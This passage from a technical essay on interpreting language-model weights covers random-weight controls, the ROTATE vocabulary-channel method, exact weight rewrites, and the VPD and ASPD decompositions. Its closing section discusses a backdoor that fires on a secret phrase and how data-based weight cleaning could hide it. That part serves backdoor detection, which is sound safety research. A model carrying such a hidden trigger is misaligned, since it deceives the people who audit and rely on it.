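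These results show that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation, because a model that learned nothing can achieve it, but they don't show that the features found in trained models are artifacts. Heap and colleagues also cite two cases where random controls did differ from trained models. Bricken and colleagues found clearly lower scores for a random one-layer transformer, and Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Later work, including *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), has continued to test these methods against random baselines.

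The models with redrawn weights resembled the trained ones more closely than the step-0 models did. Heap and colleagues think this may be because redrawing preserved the size of the weights. If so, a comparison with only the step-0 model could reflect a difference in scale instead of learned structure.

### ROTATE and its missing control

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) proposes ROTATE, a more elaborate version of the vocabulary reading. ROTATE splits a neuron's weight vector $w$ into several directions that each promote a small group of tokens, without using any text or running the model.

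The method uses kurtosis, a measure of how much of a distribution's variance comes from rare, extreme values. Kurtosis is 0 for a Gaussian distribution under the definition used here. A direction that strongly promotes a few tokens and ignores the rest has high kurtosis. Starting from $w$, ROTATE searches for a rotated vector $v$ that maximizes

$$\lambda\,\log\bigl(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(vU)\bigr) + \cos(v, w),$$

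where $vU$ contains the logits for all tokens and $\lambda$ sets the balance between kurtosis and similarity to the original neuron. The method then hides the tokens that contributed most to the kurtosis and repeats the search, 50 times per vector. It calls each result a vocabulary channel. The search kept converging on undertrained tokens, because their extreme vectors produce high kurtosis, so Avrahamy and colleagues had to exclude known cases from the start.

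A language model was used to test whether the channels describe what neurons do. It wrote a description of each channel from the channel's top tokens and from text that activated it, then wrote 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 that did not. A channel counted as faithful if the matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the others. For comparison, the model described features from sparse autoencoders in the same way.

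| Model and layer | ROTATE | Autoencoder features | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% |

In a second test, a language model chose which of five descriptions explained why a neuron fired. It picked the right ROTATE channel 49–60% of the time, versus 20% by chance. A simple vocabulary reading, which repeatedly takes the top 50 tokens of the neuron's own vector, scored 4% on the same test with 20 Gemma neurons. These results are good evidence that the channels often predict when real neurons fire. The comparison with autoencoder features also makes it unlikely that the activating text in the descriptions explains the whole effect.

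Avrahamy and colleagues also checked that the kurtosis of neurons in OLMo-2 7B is near zero at initialization and rises early in training. This provides an untrained baseline for kurtosis, but their paper does not report running ROTATE on random or untrained weights. The "random" rows in its results are chance levels for the tests, so they don't show what ROTATE would find in a neuron that learned nothing.

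The missing control matters because the method optimizes for the property it then interprets. A search over thousands of dimensions may also find a direction with high kurtosis near a random vector, because the output embeddings it is compared with are learned and similar words have similar vectors. In an analysis of 20 Gemma neurons, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the neuron's own projection. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, compared with about 128,000 for tokens chosen at random. Avrahamy and colleagues conclude that the channels reveal tokens that the ordinary projection misses, but the numbers would also fit channels whose word lists come mostly from the embeddings and only partly from the neuron.

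Two other checks have the same weakness. The method found similar channels from different random starting points, with a mean cosine of 0.9, but it might also give repeatable results on a fixed random vector. In the other check, removing the channel that best matched an input drove the neuron's activation towards zero, while removing other channels left it nearly unchanged. But that channel was selected for having the largest component of the input, so we would expect removing it to have an unusually large effect for many ways of splitting the vector.

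The control would take little compute, since the runs on 100 neurons took less than 30 minutes per layer on one GPU. Replacing each neuron's vector with a Gaussian vector of the same length and repeating the search would show how many coherent word lists the embeddings produce on their own. Running the faithfulness test on channels from the random vectors, but with the real neurons' activations, would show how much of the score depends on the learned weights.

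### Noise that a proof has to bound

Leftover randomness causes a different problem when we want to prove something about a model instead of describing it. To prove that the model gives the right answer, we need an upper bound on everything that could push it towards a wrong one, including the parts of the weights we can't explain.

Suppose the unexplained part $R$ of a layer is a 4,096-wide random matrix with entries of size $1/64$. For an input of length 1, $R$ typically contributes about $1/64$ along a particular output direction $u$. Without knowing more about the input, we can only guarantee that the contribution is at most $\lVert R^\top u\rVert$, which is about 1, or 64 times the typical size.

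The gap between the guaranteed bound and the typical contribution grows when noise passes through several layers. The input-side vector $R^\top u$ has length about 1, and each further random matrix typically keeps a vector's length about the same but could double it. If ten such matrices act in a row and we bound them one at a time, we can guarantee only that the contribution is at most $2^9 = 512$, although it is typically still about $1/64$. Multiplying the matrices together first gives a tighter bound but takes more computation. Checking every possible input would be exact but is feasible only for very small models. We can avoid this choice with a structured matrix by using its structure to find out which inputs produce large outputs.

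In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) used explanations of how small transformers work to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy. They identify the accumulation of unstructured noise as a key obstacle to short proofs. This noise limits the proof even if every learned part is explained correctly. The exception is noise that acts only on directions the architecture rules out. It contributes exactly zero on every input, so the proof can ignore it without weakening the bound.

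## Removing leftover structure before interpreting weights

The ship direction in the previous section held 98% of a matrix's squared norm and never affected the output. We can remove such structure before interpreting a matrix in four main ways: rewrite the weights without changing the function, delete a fitted random bulk, weight the matrix by its activations, or split it into pieces and keep the ones that matter. Rewriting needs no data and is the only method that never deletes anything the network uses. Splitting a small model takes billions of tokens.

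### Rewrites that leave the predictions unchanged

Let $n$ be the vector inside LayerNorm just before the learned gain $g$ and bias $b$. A linear layer that reads the result, with weights $W$ and bias $B$, computes

$$W\bigl(\mathrm{diag}(g)\,n + b\bigr) + B = \bigl(W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\bigr)\,n + (Wb + B).$$

We can therefore fold the gain and bias into the layer. TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting language models, does this for every layer that reads from the residual stream, and its *further comments* file gives the derivation. The division by the standard deviation is not linear, so it remains a separate step.

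The entries of $n$ always sum to zero, so we can also subtract each folded row's mean from its entries without changing the output. Suppose a row of $W$ is $(1, 4, 5)$ and the gains are $(2, 0.5, 1)$. Folding the gains into the row gives $(2, 2, 5)$, and centering gives $(-1, -1, 2)$. For the input $(1, 2, 3)$, with biases of zero, the original and rewritten rows both output 3.67. Centering removed 82% of the folded row's squared norm.

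We can also center the weights that write to the residual stream if every layer that reads it subtracts the mean first. A uniform shift in the logits doesn't change the softmax output, so we can center the output matrix over the vocabulary. TransformerLens' *transformer lens.HookedTransformer* explains that this changes the logits but not the log probabilities, and that it keeps readers from being misled by components that add the same amount to every logit. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so a bias on its value vectors adds the same vector at every position, and we can move it into the output bias.

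Finally, we can study an attention head through the products of its matrices, since the separate factors are partly arbitrary. The product of the output and value matrices determines what the head copies, and the product of the query and key matrices determines where it attends. Each rewrite is exact only under certain conditions:

| Rewrite | Exact when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Fold in the gain and bias | every matrix that reads the normalized vector gets the same correction | the normalization comes after the block, or the input and output embeddings must stay tied |
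| Center the weights that read | the layer reads from a LayerNorm, after folding | the model uses RMSNorm |
| Center the weights that write | all readers, including the final one, subtract the mean | the model uses RMSNorm |
| Center the output matrix | the softmax acts directly on the logits | the model first squashes the logits, as Gemma 2 does |
| Use the output-value product | we account for the value bias separately | something nonlinear acts on the values |
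| Use the query-key product | the score is a plain dot product of query and key | the model rotates or normalizes queries and keys |

The last row matters for most recent models because they use rotary position embeddings. Their heads rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on position, so we need a separate product $W_Q^\top R_r W_K$ for each distance $r$ between the two tokens, where $R_r$ is the rotation. Olmo 3 also normalizes its queries and keys, so these products give its attention scores only up to a scale that depends on the input.

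A model's weight norms can also depend on the software version used to load it. Older versions of TransformerLens folded and centered the weights by default, while the new loading method in version 3.0 keeps the original weights unless the user asks for these changes. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* page warns that methods which credit individual components for a logit give wrong results on the raw weights.

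If the conditions hold, these rewrites can't delete any behavior, so the original and rewritten models should agree up to rounding error on every input, including random tokens. But the rewrites remove very little leftover initialization. Centering a random row of 768 weights removes only about 0.13% of its squared norm on average.

### Deleting a fitted random bulk

If random-matrix theory gives an edge for the bulk, we can delete every singular value below it. This needs no activations, but it assumes that the bulk is noise. Suppose training added a piece of strength 2 to the 4,096-wide random matrix of the earlier examples. The piece appears as an outlier at 2.5, and each of the outlier's two vectors has a squared cosine of 0.75 with the true vector. After deleting the bulk, we still have to choose a strength for the outlier:

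| What we keep | Squared distance from the learned piece |
|---|---|
| The whole matrix | about 4,096 |
| The outlier at its measured strength, 2.5 | 2.75 |
| The outlier at its estimated original strength, 2 | 2.00 |
| The outlier at strength 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Nothing | 4.00 |

The best estimate of how strongly the network learned the piece is 2, but reconstructing the piece with a lower strength gives a smaller error, because the outlier's singular vectors are partly wrong. In a square matrix with noise scale 1, the strength that minimizes the error for a piece of strength $\theta$ is $\theta(1-1/\theta^2)$, which is 1.5 when $\theta = 2$. The squared error is then still almost half of what it would be if we kept nothing, so a cleaned singular vector only approximates the learned direction.

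Removing the bulk values deletes learned structure too weak to form an outlier, memorized details that look random, and random weights that later layers use. The damage can appear immediately on ordinary text. For example, when Dewage and colleagues removed bulk values from LLaMA-3, its exam score fell to the level of random guessing.

If we have the starting weights $W_0$, we can subtract them instead, which preserves weak learned pieces. A single coefficient $c$ works badly if training erased $W_0$ in some directions and left it alone in others. Suppose $W_0$ survived intact in half of the input directions and training erased it in the other half, so that $c = 0.5$. Subtracting $0.5\,W_0$ leaves half the starting values in the surviving directions and adds a negative copy of the same size to the erased ones, so the squared norm of the residue falls only by half. Subtracting $c(v)\,W_0v$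 separately for each input direction $v$ avoids this, but choosing those directions usually requires activations.

### Projecting and weighting by activations

The ship example replaced $W$ with $WC^{1/2}$, where $C$ is the average of $xx^\top$. This multiplies each input direction by its typical activation. Projection is a blunter method that keeps only a chosen set of strong activation directions. If $P$ projects onto them, the removed part is $R = W(I-P)$, and the average squared change in the layer's output is

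$$\mathbb E\,\lVert Rx\rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}\bigl(R\,C\,R^\top\bigr).$$

Projection ignores how the weights scale each direction, so it can discard a weak activation direction that the layer strongly amplifies. To find the best rank-$k$ replacement for $W$ on the data, we keep only the $k$ largest singular values of $WC^{1/2}$ and multiply the resulting matrix on the right by $C^{-1/2}$, or by a pseudoinverse if $C$ is singular.

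Suppose a layer handles three input directions independently, and one of them has an activation of 50 on one token in a million and zero on all others.

| Direction | Strength in $W$ | Typical activation | Strength in $WC^{1/2}$ | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Leftover | 4 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| Rare | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 100 |

In the raw matrix, the leftover direction accounts for 76% of the squared norm. After weighting, the common direction accounts for 99.8%. The leftover and rare directions have almost the same weighted strength, so any cutoff that removes the leftover direction will probably remove the rare one too. Removing both changes the output by only 0.2% on average, in squared size, but on the rare token it removes a contribution ten times larger than any the common direction makes.

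The ranking also depends on the sample. If rare tokens made up one in 1,000 tokens instead of one in a million, the rare direction's weighted strength would be 3.2 and it would rank first. This dependence is useful if we choose the sample to match a question. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues compare what different attention heads read and write by weighting the heads' matrices using only tokens on which a particular mechanism is active. However, they first subtract the mean activation, which discards constant inputs.

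They also compute a random control for this comparison. For each head they form $M = W_{OV}^\top W_{OV}$, where $W_{OV}$ is the output-value product, and compare two heads by the cosine between these matrices. For two random heads that each read $d_h$ of a model's $d$ dimensions, the expected cosine is about

$$\frac{d_h}{d + d_h + 1},$$

or 0.14 for $d_h = 128$ and $d = 768$. Activation weighting raises this baseline because unrelated heads then share the strong activation directions. In the extreme case where all activations lie along one direction, any two random heads would have a cosine of 1. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore apply the same weighting to random matrices to get a baseline for the weighted comparison. Without this control, a similarity created by the weighting could look learned.

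### Splitting a matrix into pieces

Activation weighting treats a direction as equally important on every input. Parameter decomposition instead looks for simple pieces, of which only a few are necessary on any one input. The method of Bushnaq and colleagues, called VPD, writes each matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta .$$

Each product $u_cv_c^\top$ is a rank-one piece. Unlike the SVD, VPD can use more pieces than the matrix has dimensions, which lets it represent features in superposition. The Delta component $\Delta$ is what remains of $W$ after we subtract the pieces.

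A second network receives the model's activations and estimates how necessary each piece is at each token, as an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. During training, VPD multiplies each piece by

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with importance 0 can take any strength. VPD sets some of the $r_c$ at random and chooses others by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible. Training keeps the model's output close to the original in both cases, while penalizing high importance, frequent use and a large $\Delta$. By definition $\Delta$ has importance 0, so the model is supposed to work with any fraction of it removed.

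The model has to keep its outputs under every combination of removals, because a decomposition can reproduce those outputs without showing how the model works. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a decomposition with one piece per training example, each chosen to produce the right answer on that example alone. Adding several of these pieces together would usually change the answers, so the decomposition would fail the stricter test.

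They applied VPD to the four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model from the first section, leaving out its embeddings. Only 9,972 of the 38,912 initial pieces stayed in use, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. The following table shows the loss without $\Delta$.

| What the model keeps | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
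| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column gives the point in the original training run at which the model had the same loss. Dropping $\Delta$ raises the loss by about 0.01, but the original model needed the last 17.6% of its training to lower the loss by that much. Keeping only the pieces that VPD classifies as necessary raises the loss to its level after about a tenth of the original training.

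A search for the most damaging strengths of the unneeded pieces did far worse. Its effect grew with the number of optimization steps:

| Search steps | Divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a uniform guess over the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8, if the divergence uses natural logarithms. Supposedly unneeded pieces can therefore make the model much worse than guessing.

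Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. Suppose 10,000 idle pieces each add 0.001 or −0.001 to some output. The contributions mostly cancel, leaving about 0.1. A search that keeps only the positive ones leaves about 5, although no single piece does anything important. To limit this kind of fine-tuning, their evaluation uses the same strengths for all 128 text passages in a batch. The damage at 320 steps is therefore not specific to individual passages, which makes it more worrying. They say the decomposition is clearly not robust to 160 steps or more, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

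VPD also takes a lot of compute. Based on the published dimensions, the network that estimates importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it analyzes. The decomposition was trained on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the model was trained on. A piece that is essential on one token in ten million would count as unused, because its average importance would be only one in ten million. Results also vary between runs. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different seeds, the best-matching output directions had an average cosine of 0.48, compared with 0.13 before training.

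### What the Delta component contains

Bushnaq and colleagues define $\Delta$ only as a difference and never describe it as leftover initialization. They point out that, unlike the pieces, $\Delta$ can have a rank above one, so it could contain complicated computations, and they penalize its size partly to prevent this. Removing $\Delta$ also measurably raises the loss, so it is not entirely vestigial.

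We can estimate whether $\Delta$ is large enough to contain the residue. The model trained for 100,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 0.0003 that fell to a tenth of that along a cosine curve. If the decay was decoupled, weights changed only by decay would shrink to about 19% of their starting size. If the starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.02, which is common but not stated in the paper, these weights would end with a typical size of 0.0038. The mean squared entry of $\Delta$ is 0.0000024, so its typical entry is about 0.0015. If a large part of each matrix kept its residue, $\Delta$ could hold only a fraction of it.

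The rest would have to be in the pieces, because the pieces and $\Delta$ add up exactly to $W$. The penalty on $\Delta$ has a coefficient of 10 million, which pushes weights out of $\Delta$ and into the pieces, whether or not the model uses them. We guess that the weights it doesn't use are in the 28,940 unused pieces. We can test this if the starting weights are available, by computing the cosine of $W_0$ with both $\Delta$ and the sum of the unused pieces, with another seed as a control.

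### Grounding the pieces in activations

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, propose a decomposition called ASPD that depends on activations even more directly. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream and pairs each of its features with one rank-one piece of a weight matrix. The piece is on exactly when its feature is active. The pieces have to reproduce the matrix's output,

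$$Wx \approx \sum_{c\ \text{active}} u_c\,(v_c\cdot x),$$

but unlike in VPD, they don't have to add up to $W$. Nor do they have to survive arbitrary removals.

Cao and colleagues compared the two methods on one matrix in each of three models, using 2 billion tokens for each decomposition. In the first test, a language model was given five pieces of text, four of which activated the same component, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. In the second test, they deleted the components most closely tied to a feature and measured how much of the resulting change was confined to that feature. The table gives this relative to deleting random components, so a value of 1 means the method did no better than random.

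| Test and method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Odd one out, VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Odd one out, VPD with importance above 0.1 | 53% | 22% | 26% |
| Edit precision, ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Edit precision, VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

ASPD clearly did better on the two larger models, but its developers ran the comparison. They used the same VPD sparsity setting for all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues say it is one of the settings that most often needs tuning. Cao and colleagues tried adjusting it automatically during training, but VPD still did poorly. Neither test measures how well a model works when it has to run on the pieces alone.

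In one control experiment, they adapted a transcoder to produce weight components, then added a penalty when the components didn't sum to $W$. The transcoder's odd-one-out scores fell from 54% to 45%, from 29% to 24% and from 60% to 36%. The components may have become harder to interpret because they had to absorb weights that the model never uses. However, removing the same penalty from a version of VPD barely changed its scores, so the evidence is mixed.

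In VPD, everything in $W$ is either in a piece or in $\Delta$, so we can look there for behavior that the training sample missed. ASPD's result leaves out the weights on any direction that its sample never activates, though those weights still affect the model if a new input activates the direction.

### An acceptance test

We can judge a cleaned matrix by putting it back into the model and comparing the outputs with the original's. The average loss isn't enough, because a cleaned model can get some tokens wrong and others right and still have the same loss. The divergence between the two models' predictions at each token detects such changes. It should be small in three tests:

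1. **Ordinary data.** Use text that played no part in the cleaning, and record the largest divergences as well as the average.
2. **Shifted data.** Use other languages, code, random tokens, undertrained tokens and any kind of text missing from the cleaning sample.
3. **Searched-for inputs.** Optimize prompts to make the two models disagree as much as possible.

Testing only on ordinary data can miss serious damage. If cleaning raises the loss by 10 on one token in a million, the average loss rises by only 0.00001. To search for damaging inputs, a good starting point is an input that maximizes $\lVert Rx\rVert$, where $R$ is the removed part of the matrix. If the layer reads normalized inputs and we have folded the gain into $R$, the length bound from the section on missing directions implies that removing $R$ changes the layer's output by at most $\sqrt d$ times the spectral norm of $R$ on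 any prompt.

Different procedures fail in different places:

| Procedure | What it may delete | Where the damage usually appears |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rewrites | nothing, if their conditions hold | any test, as a difference larger than rounding error |
| Deleting the bulk | weak learned pieces and random weights in use | ordinary data |
| Projecting or weighting | responses to rare inputs | shifted data and searched-for inputs |
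| Dropping unused pieces and $\Delta$ | rare behavior and many small contributions | shifted data, searched-for inputs and combinations of removals |

Two controls help interpret the results. The first deletes a random part of the matrix with the same norm as $R$, which shows how much damage to expect from the size of the change alone. The second adapts a check from the search for missing directions. It deletes a direction that a known rare prompt activates, which can show whether the search works. If the cleaned model fails, the redraw tests from the section on useful random weights can show whether the network needed those particular random values.

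The VPD search looks for harmful combinations of removed pieces on ordinary text, so it does not replace the third test. If we always remove the same pieces, we need to search over inputs but not over combinations. If our explanation keeps different pieces on different inputs, we need both searches.

We should also avoid training on the quantity we use to judge the result. Bushnaq and colleagues note that they could easily have made the model work almost perfectly with only the important pieces by training for that, but its performance would then have been little evidence that the pieces were right. We still have to judge how much divergence to accept. A loss difference is easier to interpret when converted into pretraining compute, as in the VPD results.

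### Is there any point in interpreting weights with data?

One reason to study weights is that they don't depend on a choice of inputs. For example, a model might contain a backdoor that makes it misbehave only when a prompt includes a secret phrase. Ordinary text wouldn't reveal the backdoor, but the weights that implement it are in the matrix. We lose this advantage when we use data to clean the weights. If the phrase activates a direction that nothing in our sample activates, activation weighting removes the backdoor from the matrix we inspect, along with the leftover initialization.

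Some researchers consider this unavoidable because they think weights can't be interpreted without data. Cao and colleagues argue that a matrix can be decomposed in many ways, and that the weights alone don't determine which decomposition matches what the model does with its activations. Superposition makes the problem worse. According to Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, even a perfect list of features would not solve it, because the interference weights between features would remain. In the Anthropic study of a tiny language model, the best way to rank these weights by importance used each token's probability, which comes from running the model on text.

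The opposing position is that we can recover part of the independence from text data. The exact rewrites and the bounds derived from the architecture hold on every input. A search over prompts depends on the model's vocabulary but not on how often people write each prompt. Comparing the weights with their starting values $W_0$ requires no text, and it could help distinguish the backdoor from residue. Directions that training never touched should still match $W_0$, apart from shrinkage, while the backdoor must have come from training. A mismatch is weaker evidence than a match, because abandoned features and Adam's by-products also differ from $W_0$.

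The first position is stronger for describing what a model usually does. A list of weights ranked without activations would put the ship direction first, and no exact rewrite would remove it unless the architecture guaranteed that the two inputs were equal. But this argument doesn't justify claiming that a model lacks some behavior, because a data-based method can delete the evidence. The second position helps only partly with that claim. The architecture usually rules out just a few directions, the bounds become loose after several layers, and a failed search doesn't prove that no harmful prompt exists.

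These positions conflict less if we keep the removed part, $R$. We can use the cleaned matrix to explain ordinary behavior, and separately compare $R$ to $W_0$ and search for inputs that activate it. In the three-direction example, the cleaned matrix would contain only the common direction. In the search, we would find a contribution of 100 along the rare direction and at most about 0.4 along the leftover one, so we would restore the rare direction and leave out the leftover one.
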